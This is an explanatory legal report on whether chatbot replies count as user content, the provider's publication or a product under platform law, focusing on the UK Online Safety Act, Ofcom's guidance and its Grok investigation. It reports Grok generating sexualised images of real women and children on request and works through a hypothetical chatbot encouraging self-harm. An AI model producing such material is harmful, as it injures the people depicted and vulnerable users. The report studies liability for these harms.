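# Whether chatbot outputs count as user content, publication or product under platform law

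## What the three categories are and what each decides

A chatbot is a program that generates text, images or sound in reply to what a person types or says. Most chatbots now run on large language models, statistical systems that learn patterns from very large collections of text and then produce a likely continuation of the text they receive. Some chatbot output is harmful, such as a false accusation against a named person, a wrong dose of a medicine, or encouragement to someone who is thinking about suicide. Platform law, the rules on who is legally responsible for online material, developed around companies that carry other people's words, and courts and regulators are still deciding how it applies to generated text. They can treat a reply as user content that the company merely carries, as the company's own statement, or as the output of a product the company made.

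The choice of category matters most to the provider, meaning the company that offers the chatbot to the public, whether or not it also trained the model. It affects whether the provider is protected against claims, what an injured person must prove, and which safety duties a regulator can enforce. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) concludes that because a chatbot cannot speak in the eyes of the law, either the user or the company is responsible when its words cause harm. Who is responsible can still be disputed, because several people usually contribute to a reply.

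### How a reply comes about

The *Model Spec* (2025), in which ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, describes how it wants its models to behave, shows who contributes what. The model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled by source. System messages come from OpenAI. Developer messages come from whoever built the application, which may be OpenAI or another company that pays to use the model. User messages contain what the person typed, and tool messages contain what other programs returned, such as the text of a web page. From this list the model generates the next message in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Nobody wrote that message beforehand, and the company's staff don't normally read it before the user does.

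OpenAI's fixed rules carry the most weight, followed by its system messages, the developer's instructions and then the user's. Text from a web page has no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives it some. Users usually see only their own messages and the replies, and may not know that system or developer messages exist. Even the developer may not know what OpenAI has inserted. When a ChatGPT conversation grows longer than the model can process, the software cuts it down, favouring the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know which parts remain.

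Before any of this, OpenAI trains its models towards the Spec, so many of the company's choices never appear as text in the conversation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the system people use also includes memory, custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a similar division of labour in an October 2026 revision, in which OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains the models to respect them, developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work subject to both. These documents are good evidence of who can put text in front of the model but weaker evidence of what it produces, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its released models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

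A user can supply nearly all of a chatbot's reply, by telling it to repeat a sentence, or little more than the topic, by asking an open question. *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI*, a think-tank paper from the American Action Forum, names the training data, the model's design and the prompt as joint influences on the reply. It reports that this can be read as the developer providing machinery that works on other people's material, or as the program composing something new. The second reading seems closer to what happens with an ordinary open question, because the user has chosen neither the wording nor the facts.

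When a chatbot searches the web, the owners of web pages also contribute to its output. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, explain that ChatGPT's search feature draws on outside search providers and material from OpenAI's partners, and returns a written summary with links. They cite a 2025 figure that ChatGPT searches for 46 percent of queries. Without search, the model relies on patterns from its training, and nobody can trace a piece of knowledge back to its source. Even when a summary links to a page, the link does not settle authorship. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the AI overviews in Google's search results rewrite other people's words, "exercising editorial discretion like a newspaper article". A false sentence in such a summary may come from the page or from the rewriting, and a claimant would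 have to compare the summary with the page to find out.

Some services add another contributor, a user who writes a character for strangers to talk to. Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, collected 2.1 million English-language greetings written by about a million users of the best-known such service. A greeting is the character's opening message, which the person opening the chat reads and the model treats as the start of the conversation. Creators can also write a long description of up to 500 characters and a definition of up to 32,000, but only 33 percent of the chatbots had a long description and only 4 percent had a definition. The sample is not random, since the researchers began with creators on the front page and followed their connections outwards. Still, it suggests that the creator of a typical character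 writes a short opening and the model generates everything the character says after it.

*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of intimate role-play on Character.AI, draws a related contrast. It argues that Character.AI is responsible for creating the content that poses the risk, whereas a fan-fiction archive hosts stories that people write. This looks right for most characters, but less obviously so for the few with a long definition, because 32,000 characters of text is enough to script much of the conversation. The users in the study disagreed about whom to hold responsible.

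### Four kinds of service

Different services have different contributors, so this report applies the legal tests to four kinds of service. A model-only chatbot talks with one person, runs no searches, and has no feature for sharing with other users. A searching assistant looks up live web pages and writes an answer from them. A character library lets users create chatbot characters that other users can talk to. A built-in chatbot is part of a social network or messaging app, as Grok is on X.

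| Service | Who supplies text, besides the provider | Who can see the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Model-only chatbot | The person chatting | That person |
| Searching assistant | The person chatting; owners of the web pages | Usually that person |
| Character library | The person chatting; the user who wrote the character | Usually that person, though others can read the character's greeting |
| Built-in chatbot | The person chatting; sometimes other members whose posts it draws on | That person in a private chat; other members if the reply appears in a shared thread |

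One brand can cover more than one row. ChatGPT is a searching assistant when it searches the web, and otherwise works much like a model-only chatbot. Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions, also bring it close to a character library. A lawyer therefore has to classify the feature that produced the reply rather than the brand.

The four types describe how a service is built, not what people use it for. A companion chatbot is one designed or used for an ongoing emotional or social relationship. A general assistant is one offered for many tasks, though some people also use it for company or advice. Either could be a model-only service.

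### What each role decides

An intermediary carries, stores or finds information that others supplied. The law shields it from some or all claims over that information, often only until it has notice of an unlawful item and fails to act. This is because a company that handles millions of messages it did not write cannot check each one, and would probably remove far too much if it had to answer for all of them. A claimant who gets past the shield must still prove the same legal wrong they would have to prove against a company without one.

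The statutes behind this role were designed around older services. According to *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers search services such as Google and services where people post material for one another, such as social networks, forums and dating apps. The EU's Digital Services Act sorts intermediaries into those that transmit information, those that keep temporary copies and those that store what users give them, with search engines somewhere among them. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects online services from claims over what their users post. Posts, search results and hosted files all contain material that someone outside the company made before the company handled it. That is not obviously true of text that a model composes on request.

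A publisher, in the sense used here, answers for its own statements. Usually the claimant must prove fault, meaning that the company knew the statement was wrong or failed to take proper care. The standard example is defamation, the law of false statements that damage a reputation. According to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*, a US claimant must prove that the defendant made an untrue factual claim that was damaging to reputation, that it reached someone other than the claimant, that the defendant was at fault, and that harm resulted. These rules presume an identifiable human speaker, but no employee of a chatbot provider chose the words. The role can also benefit companies. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026) takes from the scholars Kaminski and Jones the idea of AI as a speaker, which would bring generated text under constitutional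 protection for free speech. A provider might therefore accept the publisher label when claiming that protection but resist it when sued for defamation.

Kaminski and Jones's other construction, AI as a product, corresponds to the third role. A producer is liable for harm caused by a defective product. One kind of defect is a design defect, a flaw in the product's design that makes it unreasonably dangerous. Some legal systems apply strict liability, which means the claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the producer was careless. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes how the revision of the EU's Product Liability Directive would apply strict liability to defective AI. The claimant's evidence would then focus more on how the company built and tested the system than on what it knew about a particular sentence.

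Claimants were trying to treat the same text as both a publication and a product long before chatbots existed. Tone (2026), *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, describes two mushroom enthusiasts who in 1988 ate mushrooms that their printed encyclopedia identified as safe, and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher, arguing that the book was a defective product and that the publisher had negligently failed to verify it. The product argument has more support with a chatbot than with a book, because a court can examine a chatbot's software, settings and safety checks separately from its words. The law firm Quinn Emanuel expects the factual record on design, training and deployment to decide whether US courts see a chatbot as a neutral intermediary or a product.

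A White House framework for AI law complicates that route by recommending that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* examines the resulting problem of when a duty to design a system well becomes liability for what somebody else does with it. The line is hard to draw for a chatbot because the user's prompt is both an act by a third party and the ordinary way of operating the product.

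One company can also have all three roles at once. The provider of a character library might be an intermediary for a greeting that a user wrote, the publisher of the chatbot's replies and the producer of the software. Professional liability is not one of the three categories, though it might seem to suit a chatbot that gives medical advice. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) points out that malpractice law determines who is liable when a clinician's advice harms a patient, and that no equivalent covers a chatbot.

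### Liability after harm and duties before it

All three roles concern what happens after someone is harmed. The injured person or their family sues, and a court decides whether the company must pay damages. A regulator can act earlier. It can require a company to assess and reduce the risks of its service, and fine one that doesn't, even if nobody can identify a victim. "Duty of care" can mean either a duty that a company owes to a person, who may sue over a breach, or one that a regulator enforces.

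The UK Act is an example of the second kind. Sir Jeremy Wright was the minister in charge when the government produced the white paper that led to it. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), a transcript of oral evidence, Wright said the government chose a broader model based on a duty of care over a list of dos and don'ts because any list would go out of date almost at once. Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped to develop that model, defended it by arguing that services are not neutral about content and that companies control how they design them. Damian Collins, who chaired the committee that examined the draft, said it required companies to have systems in place, not to achieve perfection. So one harmful item does not by itself prove a breach, and a company can be in breach before any particular item comes to light.

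These regimes apply under different conditions, so a service can fall under one and not the other. A regulator's powers usually depend on the type of service. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) acknowledges that chatbots posing similar risks can have different protections, because the Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the internet or let users share content but not some that do neither. Ofcom, the UK regulator, opened an investigation into X over sexualised images created by Grok, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. A person harmed by a chatbot outside the Act could still try to sue for negligence, since that claim does not depend on whether the service has a search function.

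Conversely, coverage by the Act does not settle whether a user can recover damages. Ofcom can fine a company within the Act up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but a fine does not compensate anyone. Woodhouse notes that Ofcom also cannot resolve individual complaints. A user of a fully regulated service who wants damages still has to find a defendant that is not shielded from liability and prove a claim against it.

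### One reply, four services

Suppose a person who has been talking to a chatbot for several weeks writes that they want to hurt themselves, and the chatbot's reply encourages them. In a model-only chatbot, the only other text in the conversation is the person's own. In a searching assistant, the encouragement may echo a forum page it retrieved. In a character library, another user may have written the character to be cruel, or written a harmless greeting from which the conversation drifted. A built-in chatbot may post the reply in a group conversation where other people read it.

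If the provider claims to be an intermediary, the dispute is about who supplied the encouragement. The person supplied the subject, but that is not the same as supplying the answer. Notice is also difficult to establish, because the reply did not exist until the person received it. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport observes that chatbots talk to one person, in private, often for hours at a time. It is unclear whether a complaint about an earlier conversation would count as notice of this one.

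If the provider is a publisher, a court has to decide whether words that no employee wrote or read are the company's own statement. A defamation claim would not help the family, because encouragement to self-harm need not contain a false statement of fact about anyone. They would need another claim, probably negligence, and would have to show what the provider knew or should have known about such replies. OpenAI's 2025 Spec is relevant to this question for OpenAI, because it lists self-harm instructions among the harms a model might cause by doing as a user asks.

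Treating the provider as a producer shifts the focus from what the chatbot said to how the system works. The first question is whether the chatbot is a product, a service or just a source of words. If it is a product, the claimant must identify a defect, which might be a missing check for signs of crisis or a memory feature that kept returning to the subject. In a very long conversation, the defect could be that the software cut the earlier messages in which the person first said they were in danger. The claimant must then show that the defect caused the injury, which is hard if the person was at risk before the conversation began.

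A regulator with power over the service would instead examine whether its rules cover encouragement of self-harm, whether the provider had assessed the risk of such replies, and what the provider did about any risk it found. The regulator would not need proof that this reply injured this person, but its statute would have to cover this type of service.

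## When the UK Online Safety Act treats a reply as user content

The UK's Online Safety Act imposes safety duties on companies because of what their users generate and share. If a chatbot's replies count as user content, its provider must manage the risk they pose; if they don't, the provider may owe no duty over them. Companies therefore have a reason to argue that the replies are not user content, whereas in most arguments over platform liability they hope to show that a user supplied the harmful text, because that protects them. The Act has one test for the service and another for each piece of content, so a service can come within the Act while many of its chatbot's replies stay outside.

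### The test for the service

Section 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines a user-to-user service as an internet service on which a user may encounter content that another user generated there, uploaded or shared. A service qualifies if it has a function that allows such sharing, even if nobody has used it, and the proportion of user content makes no difference. A chatbot that lets users send conversations to each other is therefore a user-to-user service, even if almost everyone keeps their conversations private.

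Two definitions in *Part 12 Interpretation and final provisions* broaden the test. "Content" means anything that people or programs communicate through an internet service, publicly or privately, and to "encounter" content is to read, view, hear or otherwise experience it. So both private messages and public posts count, as long as another user may receive them.

The service must also have a link with the UK, such as a significant number of users there. Some services are exempt, including those where the only user content is email, text messages, live one-to-one voice calls or comments on the provider's own material. These exemptions will rarely cover a social network or a character library, because both do far more than this.

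### The test for the reply

The main duties in the *Online Safety Act 2023* apply to user-generated content. Section 55 defines this as content that a user generates directly on the service, or uploads or shares there, and that another user can encounter by means of the service.

The second step excludes a model-only chatbot's replies because only the person chatting can see them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Online Safety Act 2023 Explanatory Notes* (2023) exclude closely comparable messages from user-generated content, namely those that pass only between a user and the provider, for instance through a customer service chat. The Notes are not part of the Act and Parliament has not endorsed them, but the wording of section 55 leads to the same result.

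The first step is harder to apply because a program composes the reply. Under section 55, content still counts as a user's if the user generated it with "software or an automated tool applied by the user", and an automated tool includes a bot. A bot can also count as a user itself if its functions include interacting with user-generated content and neither the provider nor anyone acting for the provider controls it. A hobbyist's program that answers posts on a social network would qualify as a user.

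A provider's own bot cannot be a user under this rule, because the provider controls it. Similarly, the Act does not treat a provider's employees and contractors as users of its service while they are working for the provider.

Even so, what the provider's bot writes can become user-generated content if a person copies it into a post or has "applied" the bot to produce it. Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the rule on tools depends on who applies the tool, not who controls it. The firm still concludes that the output of a provider-controlled account is not user-generated, whether a person or a chatbot runs the account. That must be right for a bot that posts unprompted, but it is less convincing when a user gives the bot a photograph and tells it how to alter it, which is a natural example of applying a tool.

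Section 55 also defines "provider content" to include material published through an automated tool that the provider makes available on the service, which describes a built-in chatbot rather well. However, the section excludes user-generated content from this definition. The exclusion has the narrow purpose of deciding which comments are exempt from the duties, and Parliament may have had in mind ordinary posts that a platform's software displays. Still, it suggests that supplying the tool is not enough, by itself, to make the result the provider's content.

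### How Ofcom reads the test

Ofcom published its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* on 8 November 2024, after some distressing incidents. An American teenager had died after developing a relationship with a chatbot based on a Game of Thrones character. Users of a chatbot platform had also created "virtual clones" of real people and dead children, including the British teenagers Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey.

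Much of the letter follows directly from the Act. A service is user-to-user if several people can talk to its chatbot in a group chat, or if users can share what the chatbot generates with one another. This applies whether the chatbot is the main feature or a small part of a social network. Once a user shares generated material on such a service, Ofcom treats it like material that a person made, wherever the user generated it, so a deepfake used for fraud is treated like any other fraudulent post.

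Ofcom goes further on characters that users write. It says a service is user-to-user if people can create chatbots there and make them available to others, and that any text, image or video these chatbots create is user-generated content. Ofcom does not explain in the letter how a reply that only one person sees meets the second step of section 55, even though one of the letter's notes describes user-generated content as something other users can encounter.

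Uncertainty continued after the letter. In a Commons debate that Westminster Brief transcribed, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee complained that ministers and Ofcom had given conflicting evidence on whether the Act covers generative AI. A month later, on 18 December, Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explained that a chatbot is unregulated if it lets people interact only with the chatbot, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Because all three conditions must hold, a chatbot that searches multiple websites or databases can be regulated even if it has no user content. The explainer refers readers to the 2024 letter and contains nothing new about user-made characters.

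### Characters that users write

A chatbot service with a character library easily qualifies as a user-to-user service, because some users write characters and others open them. A published character's name, description and greeting are user-generated content, because a user wrote them and other users can read them. If a greeting encourages self-harm, the provider has the same duties over it as over a forum post.

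Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot's replies count as user content. Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, calls Ofcom's interpretation questionable because section 55 covers only content that another user may encounter. Text that stays in a chat between a user and a bot would probably not qualify, even on a service that the Act otherwise regulates.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on who generated the reply. If the visitor generated it by typing a prompt, no other user sees the result and Rei-Anderson is right. If the creator generated it by releasing a bot that answers strangers, the visitor is the "other user" and every private chat meets the condition. If the provider alone generated it with its own model, there is no user content for anyone to encounter.

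The Act's wording can be read to treat a bot's messages as its creator's content. Suppose a fraudster sets up a bot that contacts people one at a time on a messaging service. Each victim reads a different message in a private conversation, and the fraudster writes none of them. Under the rule about automated tools, the victims have still encountered the fraudster's content, and it would be strange to conclude otherwise. Someone who scripts a cruel character and publishes it for strangers is in a similar position.

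Judging by Lee and Joseph's sample, most creators do much less than that and leave nearly everything after the greeting to the provider's model. It is hard to say that a person who wrote two friendly sentences "applied" a tool to encourage a stranger to self-harm months later. Ofcom's reading therefore looks sound for a heavily scripted character and doubtful for a typical one, although Ofcom doesn't distinguish between them.

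Ofcom could argue instead that the character is a user, but the provider probably controls it through its instructions to the model and its moderation, which would disqualify it. The argument is also circular. To be a user, the bot must interact with user-generated content, but the visitor's messages are only user-generated content if another user can encounter them, and the only other possible user is the bot. Section 55 also exempts live voice communication between two users, so treating characters as users might, oddly, exempt a spoken conversation with a character but not the same conversation in writing.

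Ofcom came closest to answering the objection three weeks before Rei-Anderson published it. Its 3 February update stated that Part 3 of the Act, which contains the user-to-user duties, does not cover what a chatbot generates in a one-to-one interaction without searching or sharing (Ofcom, 2026). Taken literally, that excludes a private chat with a user-made character and contradicts the 2024 letter. But the update was about Grok, and it cites the December explainer, which relies on the letter, so Ofcom probably did not intend to withdraw its earlier view.

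The update is also unclear about share buttons. Its main text says that generated images are in scope if users can share them with other users of the chatbot, while a note describes user-generated content as content that users share with each other. If the possibility of sharing is enough, a share button could bring every reply within the duties, provided the person chatting counts as having generated it. The duties cover far fewer replies if someone must actually share them. The Act's phrase "may be encountered" favours the broader reading.

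Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) reports that in January Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi, the company behind a generative AI service called Joi.com, partly under the children's safety duty in section 12. That duty binds only user-to-user services, so Ofcom appears to have treated Joi.com as one. But the case concerns age checks for pornography, and Ofcom may be able to decide it without ruling on private replies.

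A character that its creator keeps private is a simpler case, because there is no second user. Winston Taylor distinguishes between two companion services on this basis. Replika, where each user talks to their own AI partner, seems to fall outside the user-to-user definition. Girlfriend GPT seems to fall inside it because users can share characters, even though a person could have the same conversation on either service.

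### What the duties require

Section 9 requires the provider of any regulated user-to-user service to assess the risk of illegal content. The assessment covers who uses the service, how likely they are to encounter each kind of priority illegal content, and which functions increase the risk. Priority illegal content is material that amounts to one of the terrorism, child abuse or other offences listed in the Act's schedules. The provider must also assess any significant change to the service's design before making it, and adding a chatbot would often be such a change.

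Section 10 then requires the provider to take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering priority illegal content. The provider must minimise how long such content stays up, and swiftly take down any illegal content it learns of. What is proportionate depends on the risks the provider found and on its size and capacity. The provider must also give users a way to report content and to complain.

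If children are likely to use the service, the provider needs a separate children's risk assessment. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology explains that the provider must try to keep children of all ages from encountering pornography and content that encourages self-harm, suicide or eating disorders. For bullying, hateful or violent content, the provider must protect the age groups at risk. Breaching any of these duties can lead to a fine. When it announced its investigation of X in January, Ofcom (2026) said that in the most serious cases it can ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from a service, or internet providers block it.

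Suppose the chatbot in the earlier example, which encourages a person to hurt themselves, is a user-made character whose words count as user content. If the person is a child, the provider's duty is fairly clear, because it depends on what the content encourages and not on who or what composed it. If the person is an adult, the content must amount to a criminal offence, and many offences require a particular state of mind. The Act confirms that content from a bot can amount to an offence, but Winston Taylor reads this as covering the conduct and leaving the question of intention open. If the creator wrote a script that urges visitors to hurt themselves, a provider could infer intention from it. If the character's greeting was harmless and the conversation later drifted towards self-harm, it may be impossible to find anyone who intended the encouragement.

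### Why rules about spread suit private chats badly

Both risk assessments must take account of "how easily, quickly and widely content may be disseminated". This makes sense on a social network, where a post that reaches a million people can do more damage than one that reaches ten. But a reply in a private chat reaches one person, so a provider that applied this factor mechanically would rate it as low risk, however dangerous it was to that person. Removal has a similar limitation. Taking down a forum post protects everyone who has not yet seen it, but the only recipient of a private reply has already read it by the time anyone reports it.

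Rei-Anderson argues that "loophole" is too mild a word because the whole Act is built around limiting the spread of content. Naming chatbots as regulated services might achieve little unless Parliament also rewrote the duties. The risk assessment provisions also refer to "algorithms", a word that appears 22 times in the Act without a definition. It could include a language model, but because it appears next to a reference to dissemination, it more naturally means the software that decides which posts people see.

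This criticism is fair but perhaps a little too sweeping. Dissemination is only one factor in the assessment, and section 10 also requires preventive measures, including in the design of algorithms and functions. The Act's definition of harm covers harm from the nature of content as well as from its spread. It also includes cumulative harm from repeatedly encountering the same kind of content, as might happen over months of conversation with a companion chatbot. The children's assessment must consider features that affect how much children use the service. If chatbot replies were in scope, Ofcom could use these provisions to design sensible measures for them. Winston Taylor considers the measures Ofcom has emphasised so far, such as takedown and complaints systems, almost certainly insufficient.

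A provider can often detect a harmful reply only by monitoring the conversation, and Rei-Anderson warns that a duty to monitor could also compromise users' privacy. Monitoring might still miss some harm, because a chatbot can harm someone without producing any message that is illegal or harmful in itself.

### Built-in chatbots and the Grok case

A social network is a user-to-user service whether or not it has a chatbot, so the only issue with a built-in chatbot is whether its replies are user-generated content. If the chatbot answers a member in a private chat and nobody can share the answer, section 55 excludes it, just as it excludes the reply of a model-only chatbot. If a member posts the answer, it becomes user-generated content. A reply that the chatbot's own account posts in a thread is harder to classify. Other users can encounter it, but it counts only if the member who prompted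 the chatbot generated it. It is easier to say that the member generated the reply when they dictated the result than when they asked an open question and got an unexpected answer.

Grok produced many replies whose content users had dictated. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes reports from late 2025 that people were prompting Grok to remove the clothes from photographs of real women and children. The realistic results circulated widely on X. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* explains that xAI first created Grok as a general assistant and X later embedded a version in its social network, which exposed a much larger audience to the images.

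Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. X replied in time, but Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It said the images might amount to intimate image abuse, pornography or child sexual abuse material. Ofcom examined X's systems, asking whether the company had assessed the risk before changing its service, tried to stop people in the UK from seeing illegal images, removed them quickly, and kept children away from pornography. Three days later, X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed this but continued its investigation.

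The images could count as user content in more than one way. A person who uploads or reposts an image has shared it, which is enough even if Grok made it elsewhere. If the Grok account posted the image itself, Ofcom would need to show that the person who wrote the prompt had generated the image with an automated tool. X's public position may help Ofcom show this. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes a warning from X's safety account that "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would suffer consequences, which treats the user as the one who makes the image. The warning is not a legal concession, and X could still argue that the output of an account it controls is not user-generated, as Winston Taylor's analysis would allow. Ofcom's announcements refer to people using Grok to "create and share" images and do not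 separate creating from sharing.

In its February update, however, Ofcom said that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on xAI's standalone Grok service, because the Act does not generally cover images that a chatbot makes without searching the internet. Such images come into scope if they are pornographic or if users can share them with other users of the chatbot. Ofcom was still considering whether xAI had complied with the age-check rules for pornography. The same request could therefore produce the same picture on X and the standalone service, but only X would have illegal content duties for it. X's duties would also apply once someone posted a picture made on the standalone service to X.

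Other authorities did not face this limit. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened an investigation covering both X and xAI. The European Commission had begun an inquiry in January. Parliament has since given ministers the power to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services.

Ofcom went on to test Grok on X directly. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" for February and March, in which researchers would use Ofcom-managed accounts and devices. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading on their platforms.

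On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation to concentrate on illegal content. Its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), reports that accounts without a verified adult age could still reach some pornography in certain circumstances. This was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the children's duties without making any finding on them. At that point it had not issued a provisional notice of contravention, in which it would set out its evidence for X to respond to. It aimed to publish another update before the end of 2026.

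## Search, pornography and the new UK power over standalone chatbots

A chatbot with no sharing function can still come within the Online Safety Act if it searches the web or produces pornography. Neither condition requires a user to have supplied the harmful content, which avoids much of the argument over who generated a reply. Many chatbots do neither, but in April 2026 Parliament gave ministers a power to bring them within the Act too.

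### Assistants that search the web

Section 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines a search service as an internet service that is, or includes, a search engine. A search engine must let people search more than one website or database, so a bank's help chatbot that consults only the bank's own pages doesn't qualify. A general assistant that searches live pages across the web does, even if people mostly use it for something else. If the assistant also lets users share conversations with each other, it may be a "combined service", which has the duties of both a search service and a user-to-user service.

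Ministers read the Act the same way. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), written to explain the new power to Parliament, treats chatbots that search the live internet as already regulated and contrasts them with chatbots that draw only on their underlying model.

The provider of a search service must assess the risk that people will come across illegal content through it. The provider must also run systems designed to minimise that risk for priority illegal content and any other illegal content the provider knows about. This standard is lighter than the one for user-to-user services, whose providers must take measures to prevent people from encountering priority illegal content. The lighter standard makes sense for a traditional search engine, which points to pages that somebody else controls, but less sense for an assistant whose provider controls the model that writes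 the answer.

### Whether the written answer is covered

Section 57 defines the material these duties cover. Search content means anything a person may encounter in search results or by interacting with them, for instance by clicking a link, but not what they find by clicking further from there. Search results are the content a user receives, through the operation of the search engine, in response to a search request. The request can take any form, including speech or an image.

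Suppose the person in the earlier example asks an assistant that searches the web about hurting themselves. The assistant finds a forum page that encourages self-harm, then writes a reply that repeats the encouragement and links to the page. The page is search content because the person can reach it by clicking the link, but it is less certain whether the reply is too.

A provider could argue that the search ended when the search engine returned the forum page, and that a separate program, the language model, then wrote the reply. It could also argue that the person never made a search request, because they only asked a question and the software initiated the search. On this view, the duties cover the search results but not the assistant's reply.

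The wider reading seems better. Section 57 does not limit search results to links or to other people's words. The Act also describes a search engine as a "service or functionality", a phrase broad enough to include the step that turns retrieved pages into an answer. A narrow reading would let a provider avoid the duty by paraphrasing a dangerous page instead of linking to it. In its 2024 letter, Ofcom treats a tool that answers health questions with live results from advice sites and patient forums as a search service, but classifying the service does not settle the status of every sentence it produces.

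Even the wider reading does not cover replies written without a search. If the 2025 figure that Lorente and Gardhouse cite is right, ChatGPT answers more than half of all queries that way. The duties could therefore apply to one reply in a conversation and not to the next, perhaps without the user noticing. Answers that combine search results with material from the model's training are harder to classify. The user receives such an answer as a single response to a single request, which is a reason to treat it as a whole.

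Section 57 also excludes some news material, including the websites of recognised news publishers, full copies of their articles, and links to them. An assistant's summary of a news article is none of these. If the summary counts as a search result, it seems to lack the protection that the article has.

### Pornography and age checks

Part 5 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* applies to services whose providers publish or display pornography themselves, including through an automated tool they offer on the service, rather than hosting what users upload. Section 79 expressly covers content that such a tool generates in response to a user's prompt, even if only that user can see or hear it. The definition of user-generated content excludes these private replies.

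Section 81 requires the provider to use age verification or age estimation so that children cannot normally encounter the material. The method must be highly effective at establishing whether a particular user is a child, so asking users to declare that they are over 18 is not enough. The provider must also keep a written record of its method and publish a summary.

Part 5 covers images, video and audio but excludes text-only content, presumably because Parliament had written fiction in mind. Oddly, this means a companion chatbot can exchange explicit written messages with a child without triggering the duty, but could trigger it by saying the same words in a generated voice.

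Ofcom's investigation of Novi, the company behind Joi.com, rests partly on section 12, the children's safety duty for user-to-user services. Section 12 and Part 5 apply to different material, because pornography that counts as user-generated content cannot also count as the provider's. A picture that a user uploaded with a shared character would fall under section 12, while one that Novi's software generated for a single visitor would fall more naturally under Part 5. Both duties generally require highly effective age checks, so a company gains little by arguing that its pornography belongs in the other category.

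The category matters more when the material is illegal. A provider that comes within the Act only through Part 5 must keep children away from its pornography, but the Act does not require it to assess the risk that its model will generate child abuse images for an adult. Making such images is still a crime, but this gap in the safeguards required of the company explains why Ofcom could consider age checks on the standalone Grok service but could not investigate the creation of illegal images there.

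### The chatbots that remain outside

*Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, explains that a chatbot stays unregulated only if it meets all three of Ofcom's conditions: no contact with other users, no search across multiple websites or databases, and no pornography. However, a chatbot that writes sexual text but produces no pornographic images, video or audio is still outside Part 5.

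An ordinary model-only chatbot meets all three conditions, while a searching assistant, a character library and a built-in chatbot each fail at least one. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026), another law firm's note, concludes that many standalone chatbots fall outside the regime. The conditions have little to do with how dangerous a chatbot is, since a provider could leave the regime by removing web search and a share button without making the remaining conversations any safer.

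### What section 216A allows ministers to do

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April. Section 248 inserts section 216A into the Online Safety Act. The new section took effect immediately but does not itself impose duties on any provider. It allows the Secretary of State to amend any provision of the Online Safety Act by regulations, with one exception described below. The regulations must aim to reduce the risk of harm to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences.

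An "AI service" is an internet service that can generate AI content, or has a part that can, whatever proportion of its content is AI-generated. This covers all four kinds of chatbot service, along with image generators, coding tools and ordinary websites with a writing assistant. Ministers can narrow this scope in the regulations by exempting particular kinds of service or setting thresholds, and can make different rules for different tools. The regulations can also apply to foreign companies if the service has the kind of link with the UK that the Act already requires.

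Section 216A lists existing duties that ministers may apply to AI services, either unchanged or in a similar form.

| Existing provisions | What a provider of an AI service might have to do |
|---|---|
| Sections 9 and 10, or 26 and 27 | Assess the risk of illegal content and take measures against it |
| Sections 20 to 23, or 31 to 34 | Let people report content and complain, consider free expression and privacy, and keep records |
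| Sections 38 and 39 | Act against fraudulent advertisements |
| Section 66 | Report child sexual exploitation and abuse content |
| Parts 6 and 7 | Pay fees, give Ofcom information, and face investigation and fines |

The new duties could be stricter than the existing ones in one respect. Some existing duties cover only priority illegal content, but ministers may extend the equivalent duties for AI services to all illegal content.

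The power does not cover harmful but legal material. The list omits sections 11 and 12, which protect children from certain harmful content whether or not it is criminal, and the purposes of section 216A would not support copying them. A provider might therefore have to stop its chatbot from encouraging suicide, which is a crime, but not from praising extreme dieting to a 13-year-old. Ministers also could not use the power against a companion chatbot merely because it makes users emotionally dependent.

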